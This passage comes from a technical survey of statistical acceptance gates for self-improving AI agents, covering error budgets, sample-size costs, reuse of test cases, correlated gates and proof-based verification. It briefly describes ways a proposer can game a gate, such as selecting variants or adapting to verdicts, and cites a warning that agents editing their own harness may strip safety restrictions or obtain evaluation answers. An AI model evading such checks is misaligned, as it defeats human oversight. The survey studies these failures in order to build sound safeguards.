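5. It adopts the candidate if the test passes, and otherwise keeps the current system. In either case the reserved budget is gone, even if something interrupted the attempt.

Any valid test will do at step 4, including the betting test, and the union bound then gives the lifetime guarantee explained earlier.

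The candidate must not be able to alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget. Wu and colleagues put these in a protected layer and note that any change to the layer needs its own argument.

The team also has to decide whether it is adopting a particular trained model or the method used to train it. Tests on one trained model measure only that model's performance, so the team would need repeated training runs to find out whether the method would produce another good model.

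### What the evidence costs

Wu and colleagues give a formula for a simple test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded results can stray from its true value. If the true improvement is μ on a score between 0 and 1, the test accepts it with probability at least 1 − β when the number of pairs n satisfies

n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))².

The table applies this to an improvement of 0.05 with a 90% chance of acceptance, so β is 0.1.

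| Attempt k | Level 0.05/[k(k+1)] | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 40 | 9,500 |
| 10 | 1 in 2,200 | 14,700 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 20 million | 25,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 20 trillion | 39,800 |

Attempt 1,000 has a far stricter level than attempt 1 but needs only 2.7 times as many pairs. The first 1,000 attempts together need about 23 million pairs. A uniform schedule for exactly 1,000 attempts would need about 17 million, so allowing attempts to continue indefinitely takes about a third more evidence.

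Detecting small improvements takes far more pairs than detecting larger ones at later attempts. An improvement of 0.01 needs 25 times as many pairs as one of 0.05, or about 236,000 at the first attempt. A self-improving system that has already found its large improvements will therefore need more and more pairs even if its allowed error never shrinks.

The formula also gives a worst-case number of pairs, because it allows for results that vary as widely as possible. If the candidate and the current system differ on only a fifth of the cases, a standard paired test needs about 840 pairs at attempt 1 and 3,500 at attempt 1,000.

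If a team caps the evidence per attempt, the previous section's limit for bounded likelihood ratios can apply. Wu and colleagues prove a version of that limit for their test with at most 512 observations, each plus or minus one. The likelihood ratio can then be as high as 2^512, so the result doesn't show when acceptances will become rare.

### The 2,000-run experiments

Wu and colleagues tested their gate on two simulated problems, with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds in each setting. In the first problem, the system calculated 36 integrals numerically and chose how many subdivisions of the interval to use, from 8 to 64, starting at 16. A configuration's score was the share of integrals calculated to within a fixed tolerance, so the researchers knew the exact value of every change.

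A change first had to look better on eight paired tasks. The confirming gates then used a betting test and checked it after 32, 128, 512 and 1,024 pairs. These are the results with a tolerance of 0.001:

| Gate | Runs with at least one wrong adoption | Average final score | Pairs used per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Separate 5% tests | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
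| Lifetime budget of 5% | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Confirmation prevented many errors, but most of its benefit didn't depend on the lifetime budget, since separate tests did just as well with fewer pairs. The benefit also depended on the problem. With a tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone made no errors and reached the same score as the other two gates, 60.96%, using less than a third of the evidence that the lifetime budget required.

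The second problem is the simulated stream of helpful, neutral and harmful changes from the section on error budgets. The best changes improved performance by 0.25 in two settings and by 0.10 in the other two. In one setting of each pair, good changes became more common as the system improved. Each bet in the betting test was a fifth of the money available at that point, and the test stopped after at most 512 observations.

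| Largest improvement | Good changes become more common | Useful acceptances per run, separate tests | Useful acceptances per run, lifetime budget | Pairs per run, separate tests | Pairs per run, lifetime budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | No | 5.36 | 5.03 | 5,960 | 7,135 |
| 0.25 | Yes | 7.54 | 7.09 | 5,969 | 7,689 |
| 0.10 | No | 1.30 | 0.32 | 6,524 | 6,737 |
| 0.10 | Yes | 1.35 | 0.32 | 6,554 | 6,750 |

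The lifetime budget reduced useful acceptances by about 6% when improvements were large and by about 75% when they were small. It also prevented the errors described earlier, but nearly all of those were harmless.

The test causes part of the large loss. When the gate stakes a fifth of its money, the money tends to grow only if the improvement is above about 0.1007, which is slightly more than the improvement from the best changes in the last two rows. Splitting the money among six bet sizes didn't help within 512 observations. For an improvement of 0.10 at the level for step 10, it lowered the chance of acceptance from the 4.6% mentioned earlier to 1.7%.

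### A short run with a real model

Wu and colleagues also ran the full procedure on an image classifier, with a limit of two attempts. They trained the classifier for 90 epochs (passes through the training data) on ImageNet-100, a set of images in 100 categories. In each round, they made three copies of the classifier, trained each for another 20 epochs at a different learning rate, and submitted the best one. For the test, they drew 25,000 images at random, with replacement, from a pool of 49,968 that they had not used in training.

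The first candidate was right on 3,941 of the draws where the current model was wrong, and wrong on 954 where the current model was right, so the system adopted it. The second candidate had gained 0.43 percentage points on the development data, but the corresponding counts on the fresh draws were 401 and 405, and the system rejected it. On a further 12,804 images, the original model scored 65.36%, the adopted model 77.35%, and the rejected candidate 77.39%, so the rejection gave up a gain of 0.04 percentage points on those images.

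Each confirmation test took about half a minute, while training and development checks took about four hours. Confirmation would take a much larger share of the time for an agent whose test cases are all long tasks. The run shows that the procedure works in practice, but two decisions are too few to estimate how often it errs. A separate 5% test would also have led to the same two decisions.

Drawing fresh images from the same pool for each attempt keeps the test valid for that pool, even if an image appears in several attempts. It doesn't guarantee that the improvement holds for images outside it.

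### PACE and separate guarantees for each decision

PACE, which Gao and colleagues compared with TRUST, is a gate without a lifetime budget. It uses the betting test described above and accepts a candidate when the money reaches 20. ZayxShawn states that this bounds the probability of error for each candidate, not for a whole run. If 1,000 bad candidates arrive, the guarantee allows an average of up to 50 false acceptances.

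ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 language models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) that repeatedly edited their own instructions. The gate scored each edit on 40 development questions, and 120 separate questions measured whether the edit had helped. In one experiment on school mathematics problems, the starting instructions included a deliberately harmful line, so removing it was a large improvement among many useless edits. The comparison gate, called greedy, accepted any edit that raised the development score.

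| Model | Gate | Edits accepted per run | Accepted edits that didn't help | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 |
| 1.5 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 |
| 3 billion | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 |
| 3 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 |

PACE found the one real improvement in all five runs with each model, and by stopping early it used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance. Its higher average gain on the larger model is less certain, since the greedy results varied widely between runs. When ZayxShawn made the harmful line milder, so that removing it raised the score by about 18 points, PACE gained 14.

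In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them didn't help. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE made at most one edit across three runs with each model, for a total of two. The reported rates imply that both were errors.

ZayxShawn argues against correcting for the number of tests, because a version that controlled the false discovery rate sometimes missed the real improvement. That choice is reasonable for prompt edits that a team can easily undo, but less convincing for long deployments. The experiments also reuse the same 40 questions in every round, which can break even the guarantee for each candidate once the proposer has learned from them. The theorem does not cover this reuse, and ZayxShawn treats its effect as something to measure.

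### Certificates for an unlimited series of edits

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* describes SEA, a system for agents whose language model stays fixed while they change their own instructions and working limits. SEA's edit gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower confidence bound, valid at every stopping time, on the improvement. It then subtracts a penalty for the possibility that the edit changes the conditions under which SEA judges it. The gate allocates its budget by the logarithmic schedule from the earlier section, so it needs no fixed horizon.

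The gate accepts an edit if the resulting bound is no lower than a small negative tolerance. A slightly harmful edit can therefore pass without counting as an error, as it can under TRUST. The penalty also depends on a number that the operator must supply, because SEA has no valid way to estimate it during use. The paper leaves open whether the combined system keeps its error guarantee.

The experiments provide little evidence about the edit gate because the full system didn't include it. With GPT-5.5, the full system solved 34 of 52 software-repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with 29 for a control version with all its algorithms turned off. The gate took about 90 minutes per round, while the rest of the system took about 7.

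When the gate ran alone, it accepted no edits, so this was effectively another run of the control version. The agent solved 36 tasks, compared with 29 in the original control run, and the seven-task difference was due to chance. That difference is larger than the five-task gain reported for the full system, so a single run each of the full system and the control can't establish that gain.

With 52 pairs and a level of 0.025, the simple Hoeffding test would require an observed improvement of about 38 percentage points, so it is unsurprising that the gate accepted nothing.

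### Improving on failures without losing earlier successes

Cai and colleagues study changes to an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Such agents usually learn from tasks they failed, so a change may fix those tasks and break others. The proposed gate therefore measures how much the change adds to the overall score through the failed tasks, and the average size of the score change, up or down, on tasks that previously succeeded.

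If an agent fails a share Z of its tasks, a change's overall improvement is at least the gain it adds through those failed tasks minus (1 − Z) times the average amount by which scores on the other tasks move. For example, if the agent fails 20% of its tasks, the change adds 0.10 through those failures, and scores on the other tasks move by 0.05 on average, then the overall improvement is at least 0.10 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06. The gate subtracts allowances for sampling error from this bound and accepts the change only if the result is above zero. If the error probabilities of all the gate's decisions add up to at most the budget, then with probability at least one minus the budget, the total improvement is at least the sum of the improvements the gate guaranteed.

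This rule stops working as the agent gets better because it counts the whole permitted movement on successful tasks as a loss, even if scores there only went up. In the example, the permitted movement is 0.05, so the gate can't accept any further change once the agent's average score reaches 0.96, or a little less with sampling error. Cai and colleagues give a second rule that subtracts only the measured losses and can still accept changes beyond that point, but it needs more evidence as the possible improvement shrinks. They also prove that in the worst case no valid gate can avoid this increase.

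In their experiment, three methods each produced 96 modifications for an agent that solves data-science programming problems from the DS-1000 benchmark. In repeated tests on 56 separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of the modifications appeared to meet the target. With evidence from only 48 validation tasks, the gate accepted 2 of the 288 modifications.

One rejected modification had an estimated contribution of 0.146 through failed tasks, well above the required 0.05, but its lower confidence bound was 0.038. Further runs supported a real improvement, so the gate had rejected a good candidate because there was too little evidence, as the sample-size formulas predict. However, the target in this experiment allowed an average movement of 0.50 on successful tasks. Under Cai and colleagues' condition, meeting that target guarantees an overall improvement only if the agent was failing more than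 90% of its tasks.

### Limiting what the system can become

More validation data may not be enough if the system keeps expanding the range of models it can become. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, measure this range by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the available models can label in every possible way. A family of models with a high VC dimension can fit a small data set perfectly by chance, so a good score on that data is weak evidence of how the model will perform on new data.

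Suppose a system separates two classes with a polynomial and raises the degree whenever this improves its score. If nothing limits the degree, the system can eventually fit any labels. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps a general guarantee of learning from limited data if and only if the VC dimension of the set of models it can reach stays bounded. Their two-gate policy therefore accepts a change only if it improves the validation score by a set margin and keeps the system under a capacity limit that depends on the amount of training data.

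The guarantee has to hold for every possible data distribution, so a system that exceeds the capacity limit may still learn well on the data it encounters. The proof also assumes independent examples from an unchanging distribution, which a system that affects its own tasks may not have. A gate operator may need more test cases as the candidates become more flexible, as well as when the number of decisions grows.

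### Average improvement is not safety

All these tests certify that a candidate improves the average of a declared score, not that it is safe. Suppose a candidate solves an extra 6% of tasks but deletes the user's files once in every 1,000 tasks, and the score counts a deletion as one more failed task. Its average improvement is still 0.059, so more evidence would only make the gate more likely to accept it. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit rare catastrophic losses.

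Improving one measure of safety can also make another worse. *SHE* (2026), which studies agents that revise their own safety harnesses, reports that updates to two existing frameworks could lower the success rate of attacks but reduce safety in ordinary use or make the agent less useful under attack. A gate that tested only the attack success rate would accept these updates.

An operator can use the same statistical methods for safety by scoring harm and testing whether its rate is below a fixed limit. The guarantee then covers only harms that the scoring detects, and harms that are rare and serious may need very many test cases. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can't interfere with the safeguards. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent allowed to edit its own harness may remove safety restrictions written there, or get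 the answers directly during evaluation. The paper recommends keeping safeguards outside the harness and reviewing the evolved code before use.

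## Measuring a very small false-acceptance rate

An error budget limits the cumulative risk only if the rates entered into it are correct. For a statistical test on fresh data, a proof establishes the error level α_k. No such proof exists for the false-acceptance rate of a trained classifier, a language-model reviewer or a person, or for the error floor of a statistical gate, so the operator has to measure these. Long deployments require rates so low that most tests of practical size will record no false acceptances, and the operator then has to decide what that result shows about the true rate.

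### The rule of three

Suppose a gate rejects all n unsafe candidates in a test. If its false-acceptance rate is δ and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − δ)^n. The 95% upper limit is the δ at which that probability equals 5%, since a gate with any higher rate would pass cleanly less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms of (1 − δ)^n = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − δ) = −3.00. For small δ, ln(1 − δ) is almost exactly −δ, so the limit is about

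δ = 3/n.

If a gate is tested on n independent cases it should reject and accepts none of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-acceptance rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. One false acceptance in the test raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. For 99% confidence with no false acceptances, the limit is about 4.6/n.

With B = 0.01 spread evenly over 1,000 decisions, δ may be at most 0.00001 at each step, and showing this takes about 300,000 unsafe cases. Under the indefinite schedule 0.01/[k(k+1)], the limit on δ at step 1,000 is about one in 100 million, and showing that takes about 300 million unsafe cases. If only a fifth of the team's candidates are unsafe, the team has to label five times as many candidates as the number of unsafe cases it needs.

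A gate's true false-acceptance rate must also be well below the limit for the gate to have a good chance of passing. A gate with a true δ of exactly 0.00001 would make three false acceptances on average in 300,000 cases, and would have only a 5% chance of making none. For a 90% chance of passing, its true δ must be about 1/28 of the limit.

The previous section's gate reaches a δ of one in a million with 23 measurements per candidate if the measurement errors are independent. Checking that rate by counting false acceptances would take three million unsafe cases.

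The test cases also have to be independent. If a team makes 300,000 cases by rewording 300 originals, and the gate treats all versions of an original alike, the test is only as informative as one with 300 cases, and the limit is 1%. The labels have to be accurate too. If one in 10,000 cases labeled unsafe is actually safe, a set of 300,000 contains 30 cases that the gate may correctly accept, so someone has to examine every acceptance before counting it as an error.

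### How fast the data requirement grows

Scrivens claims that the number of labelled examples a learned gate needs for δ_n to fall as c/n^p grows at least as fast as n^(2p). The rule of three gives 3/δ_n, which grows only as n^p. For δ_n = 0.01/n² at step 1,000, the rule of three requires 300 million cases, while a Hoeffding bound, which has the same squared form as Scrivens's, requires about 15 quadrillion.

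Scrivens starts from a standard upper bound on the gap between a classifier's error on its training data and its true error. This bound shrinks roughly as √(d/m), where m is the number of examples and d is the VC dimension. Setting it equal to a target ε and solving for m gives roughly d/ε². An upper bound on the gap shows that this many examples are enough, but Scrivens treats the figure as the minimum a gate must have.

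The square in 1/ε² also comes from allowing for any error rate. If the true error rate is δ, the rate measured on m cases has a standard deviation of √(δ(1 − δ)/m). When δ is near one half, this is about 0.5/√m, so measuring the rate to within ε takes about 1/ε² cases. When δ is about as small as ε, the standard deviation is only about √(ε/m), which falls to ε once m reaches 1/ε. Similarly, in learning theory, about d/ε training examples are enough, apart from a logarithmic factor, if the classifier makes no errors on them.

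Scrivens's practical conclusion still holds after the correction, at least for a team that relies on counting errors. If the team gets a fixed number of new labelled cases at each step, its total supply grows in proportion to n, while the number it needs grows as n^p, which is faster for every p above 1. The same problem arises with every decreasing schedule that has a finite sum. The steps from n/2 to n use at least nδ_n/2 of the error budget, and this amount must shrink to zero if the sum is finite. The required number of cases, 3/δ_n, therefore grows faster than n and eventually exceeds the supply. With a fixed horizon and an even split, however, B = 0.01 requires 300 unsafe cases per planned decision, whatever the number of decisions.

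Scrivens also simulated a logistic-regression gate that received five new examples per step, with a separation of 0.5 between safe and unsafe candidates. By the n^(2p) formula, the gate had too few examples at all 200 steps, and its δ values summed to 41.17. This total is weak evidence for a data shortage, because safe and unsafe candidates overlapped so much that any gate accepting a fair share of the safe ones would have had a high δ even with unlimited data.

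### Limits known from software reliability

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants encountered these limits decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Its average time to failure would have to be about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see it fail. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

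Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but run quickly in tests. At one input per day and 0.1 seconds per test, the same requirement would take 1.3 years. Many automated safety gates fit this description. At one second per case, a gate could process 300,000 cases in three and a half days on one machine. Finding 300,000 different unsafe candidates with reliable labels is likely to be much harder.

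Repairing a system after each failure helps less and less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, analysed test data from a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults are rare, so each takes a long time to find and adds little to the failure rate. A team that retrains its gate on every missed case should probably expect similar diminishing returns. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the earlier test record doesn't automatically apply to the repaired version.

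Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how likely a clean record is to continue. If an observer has no prior opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run without failure for time t₀ has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running without failure for a further time t. It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. For test cases, the chance that the next N unsafe candidates will bring no false acceptance is about n/(n + N) after n clean cases. A 99% chance of no false acceptance in the next 1,000 would require 99,000 clean cases. This is fewer than the rule of three requires because the calculation averages over the possible rates instead of using an upper limit, but both numbers grow in proportion to N.

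The same reasoning applies to a developer's track record. If all n earlier products met their requirements, and each had the same unknown chance of doing so, an observer with no prior opinion should estimate the next product's chance as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 safe releases, that is 95.5%, assuming the next release resembles the earlier ones.

### What prior evidence can add

An assessor who wants to claim more needs other evidence, such as an analysis of the gate's design or experience with similar gates. Conservative Bayesian inference can use this evidence without overstating it. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior distribution that fits those beliefs and gives the worst result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves this problem exactly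 for the probability that a system will handle its next m demands correctly after k correct ones.

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that δ is at most 0.00001 and has no view about how the other 10% is distributed. Under the worst prior, δ has a 90% chance of being exactly 0.00001 and a 10% chance of being a single higher rate, low enough for the gate to have plausibly passed the tests so far but high enough to cause errors later. The table gives the resulting chance of no false acceptance among the next 1,000 unsafe candidates, alongside the figure for an observer with no prior opinion.

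| Clean cases so far | No prior opinion | 50% sure that δ ≤ 0.00001 | 90% sure that δ ≤ 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 82% | 96.4% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 96.4% | 98.6% |
| 100,000 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 99.0% |

After 1,000 clean cases, the difference between 50% and 96.4% comes entirely from the assessor's stated beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that evidence usually justifies such strong beliefs, at least when those beliefs are based on the method of development. The values in the last two columns can't exceed 99.0%, however many clean cases follow, because the assessor never rules out a δ of exactly 0.00001. To claim more than 99.0%, the assessor would have to state how likely even lower rates are.

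The method was originally used for systems such as reactor protection software, where testers expect no failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends it to self-driving cars because AI systems do fail in operation. All these calculations assume that outcomes are independent given the failure rate. Salako and Muhammad point to earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the conservative results considerably. *CUBICS* (2026) still describes proof by miles driven as impractical for rare catastrophic events.

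### Extrapolating from small evaluations

A clean test treats a case that the gate nearly accepted the same as one it would never accept. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, recover some of the lost information. A language model's answer to the same query varies, so each query has its own probability of producing a given bad behavior, which they call its elicitation probability. They use the highest of these in a small evaluation to predict the highest in a large deployment:

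1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in the evaluation.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score at that point is the forecast of the highest score among n queries.

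Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples, predicts such a straight line for many distributions. The method should suit a gate that samples its verdict from a language model, because each unsafe candidate then has its own probability of acceptance. Jones and colleagues tested it on the behavior of Claude models rather than on gates.

For 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated large sets of queries and mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all evaluation and deployment sizes, 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were that close. The table compares the method's average errors, in orders of magnitude, with those of a simpler method that fits a curve to all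 the scores instead of only the highest ones.

| Forecast | Error of the new method | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Probability of at least one bad answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the finding that 72% were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The new method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku was more realistic because it counted sampled answers that contained useful information. Its average error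 was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The third row is closest to cumulative risk, and its average error is a factor of 20. That is accurate enough to warn a team of a problem despite a clean evaluation, but too imprecise to certify a budget of 0.01 unless the forecast is far below it. The longest extrapolation was about a thousandfold. Jones and colleagues drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source and did not test users who adapt to the model's answers. Any kind of query missing from the evaluation has no effect on the fitted line.

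### Reusing the same test cases

Reusing test cases across decisions can make the measured false-acceptance rate lower than the true rate. The number of extra cases a team needs to guard against this depends on what the proposer learns from each decision.

Suppose a gate accepts a candidate if the candidate does no harm in n test cases. A candidate is unsafe if it does harm in more than one case in 1,000, and the team wants at most a 5% chance that any of 1,000 unsafe candidates passes. If the proposer fixes all the candidates in advance, the union bound guarantees this when 1,000 × 0.999^n is at most 0.05, which takes about 9,900 cases. The team can use the same cases to test every candidate.

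If the proposer sees each verdict before choosing the next candidate, there are two possible second candidates, four possible third ones, and about 2^1,000 possible candidates in all. Any of them might happen to suit the test cases, so the union bound has to cover them all.

| What the proposer learns | Test cases needed in total |
|---|---|
| Nothing until all 1,000 decisions are over | 9,900 |
| Each verdict, with the gate stopping after 10 acceptances | 57,000 |
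| Each verdict, with no limit on acceptances | 696,000 |
| Anything, with fresh cases for every candidate | 9.9 million |

The second row is much lower than the third because far fewer histories are possible with at most ten acceptances. The testing system ease.ml/ci uses this kind of count to set its sample sizes with and without feedback. Sharing cases still requires far fewer cases than replacing them, but only if the proposer sees only the verdicts. A proposer that sees full scores, or the cases themselves, can adapt much faster than these figures allow for.

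Other methods restrict what the proposer sees. The Ladder, designed for machine-learning competitions, publishes a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin. The reusable holdout reports a result from the hidden data, with some noise added, only when that result differs noticeably from the one on the training data.

TRUST, the gate that limits the false evolution rate, instead requires stronger evidence as it reuses more validation examples. Gao and colleagues rescale the difference between the candidate and current agents to run from 0 to 1, so a tolerated loss of 10 percentage points corresponds to an average of 0.45. Before each draw, the gate calculates ζ, the probability that the next validation example has been used before, and raises the boundary from 0.45 to 0.45 + ζβ. If β is 0.05 and half of the remaining examples have been used before, the boundary is 0.475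 and the tolerated loss falls to 5 points. If all of them have been used before, the boundary is 0.5 and the gate tolerates no loss.

The correction is valid if reusing examples inflates a bad candidate's measured performance by at most β on average. Gao and colleagues assume this but give no method for estimating β. A β that was large enough after ten rounds may be too small after a thousand, because the proposer has had much more feedback by then.

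### Retries and selection

A proposer may also resubmit a rejected candidate. This can help only if the gate's verdict on the same candidate varies, as the verdicts of people and language models do. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

That formula is right for a single case, but it usually overstates the success rate across a test set, because p differs between cases. In every column of this table, the average first-attempt success rate is 1%.

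| Attempts | Same p for every case | p varies as Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 2% of cases have p = 50%, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 37% | 2.0% |

The easiest cases succeed within a few attempts, and the remaining cases have a lower probability of success per attempt (p), so the success curve can flatten even if the gate doesn't become stricter with repeated attempts. A team can't calculate success over many attempts from the first-attempt rate alone. An evaluation should therefore report success by number of attempts or estimate p for each case. Similarly, when a gate's error rate is unknown, averaging over its possible values makes a long clean record more likely than the average error rate alone would suggest.

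Jones and colleagues found that elicitation probabilities varied widely across queries, with many above zero but below 1%. They also found that at least one bad answer can be likely even when no single query is likely to produce one, because small probabilities add up over many queries. The flattening in the table is therefore little reassurance to an operator who receives many different unsafe candidates.

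Every attempt counts as a decision in the error budget. If each of 1,000 unsafe candidates may get up to ten attempts, B = 0.01 allows a δ of one in a million per attempt. The rule of three then requires three million unsafe cases, compared with 300,000 with one attempt per candidate.

Retries become more dangerous when the proposer changes the candidate after each rejection. The chance of success may then rise with each attempt, and 1 − (1 − p)^k can underestimate the cumulative risk. A proposer can also raise its chance of success without feedback from the gate, by choosing among many variants before submitting one. Suppose the gate accepts 1% of unsafe candidates and its scores are Gaussian. The proposer makes 100 unsafe variants and submits the one that scores highest on its own test. If that test has a correlation of only 0.5 with the gate's score, the gate will accept the chosen variant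 about 11% of the time. If the two scores agree perfectly, the acceptance rate rises to 63%. A δ measured on randomly chosen unsafe candidates does not account for this selection.

### Gates with a shared blind spot

Requiring several gates to agree can produce a very low false-acceptance rate if their errors are independent. For example, if two such gates each accept 1% of unsafe candidates, both will accept only one in 10,000. This would mostly solve the measurement problem, because each gate's 1% rate is easy to measure.

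Butler and Finelli examined this argument for software with three separately written versions and a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, that is roughly one failure per 100 million hours. Without independence, the probability of failure in any given hour could be from zero to about 1%.

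Experiments have contradicted the independence assumption. In the best-known one, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The average failure rate was 0.0007 per input, and versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Separate teams may make similar mistakes, but Littlewood and Strigini explain that versions would still tend to fail together even if they didn't, because some inputs are harder than others. A failure by one version is evidence that the input is hard and that the next version will fail too.

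Suppose 1% of unsafe candidates are hard, and each gate accepts 90% of these but only 0.1% of the others. Each gate's overall δ is then about 1%. If the gates err independently on any given candidate, both accept a hard one 81% of the time, so their joint δ is 0.81%. The second gate removes only about a fifth of the errors instead of 99%. A third gate of the same kind would reduce the joint δ to 0.73%.

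An operator therefore has to test the gates together. If two gates each reject all of the same 3,000 unsafe cases, the test supports an upper limit of 0.1% on each gate's false-acceptance rate, and only the same limit on the rate at which both accept an unsafe case. Multiplying the two limits to get one in a million would assume that the gates fail independently. Butler and Finelli conclude that feasible experiments can disprove independence but can't confirm it at very low failure rates.

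Scrivens argues correctly that a group of classifiers that accepts only when all agree is itself a classifier, so the impossibility theorem still applies. A second gate can still help if it observes something different, because the group then has better measurements and a higher ROC curve. In the example, a second gate that accepted only 10% of the hard candidates would cut the joint δ to 0.09%. An operator should therefore choose a second gate for its performance on the cases that the first one misses, even if its average δ is worse.

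### When the candidates change

A test measures δ for one mix of unsafe candidates. In the example, if the share of hard candidates in that mix rises from 1% to 10%, a single gate's δ rises from 1% to 9.1% although the gate itself hasn't changed. Using two of the original gates hardly helps, since their joint δ rises to 8.1%.

Software engineers face the same problem when a program's environment changes. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that in 1993 nobody knew how to predict it at one site from tests at another. A proposer that learns from rejections similarly changes the mix of proposals the gate receives.

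One precaution is to test each known category of unsafe candidate separately and use the highest upper limit on the false-acceptance rate. That limit holds for any mix of those categories, but doesn't cover new ones. Testing 20 categories takes 20 times as many cases, plus some more to keep 95% confidence in all the limits at once.

When rates are this low, monitoring for errors is unlikely to catch a rise in δ in time. Suppose a gate's δ drifts from 0.00001 to 0.0001. Over 1,000 unsafe candidates, the expected number of false acceptances rises to 0.1, ten times the budget of 0.01, but the chance of seeing no errors is still 90%. Even if someone correctly labelled every candidate afterwards, about 30,000 unsafe ones would have to arrive for a 95% chance of seeing at least one false acceptance. An operator can instead monitor the candidates' measured features, which may shift long before an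 error appears, though such a shift doesn't reveal how far δ has moved.

An operator who changes the gate can sometimes keep using the old evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes conservative Bayesian methods that carry over evidence of safe operation from before a change, if the assessor can justify believing that the change was an improvement. Retraining a gate can fix known misses and create new ones, so the assessor needs separate evidence that the retrained gate is better.

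## Replacing estimates with proofs

A gate that accepts only candidates it can prove safe doesn't need to measure a tiny error rate. Scrivens calls such a verification gate sound if every candidate it accepts is safe. By definition, a sound gate has δ = 0 at every step, so its false-acceptance rates add up to zero over any horizon. The only error it can make is to reject a safe candidate because it found no proof.

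### The Gödel machine

The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, described in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003). The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher and a list of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, the possible environments and a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over its remaining lifetime. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof. It can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so every step is valid.

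The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that doing so now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile.

If its axioms are true, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine never adopts a rewrite that lowers its expected utility. This doesn't guarantee safety, because a rewrite with a 1% chance of disaster can still pass if it raises expected utility enough. The proof also applies only to environments that fit the axioms. The machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove, and Schmidhuber accepts this as a basic limit that remains even with unlimited computing power.

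### The Lipschitz ball

Scrivens's gate proves something much simpler, that a candidate is too close to an already checked system to behave very differently. For a robot controller, it works like this:

1. Find a controller, with parameters θ₀, that never hits an obstacle in a fixed list of simulated scenarios.
2. Record its margin m, the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle at any moment in those scenarios.
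3. Find a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that changing the parameters by a distance x never moves the robot's path by more than Lx.
4. Divide to get a radius, r = m/L.
5. Accept a candidate if its parameters lie within a distance r of θ₀, and reject it otherwise.

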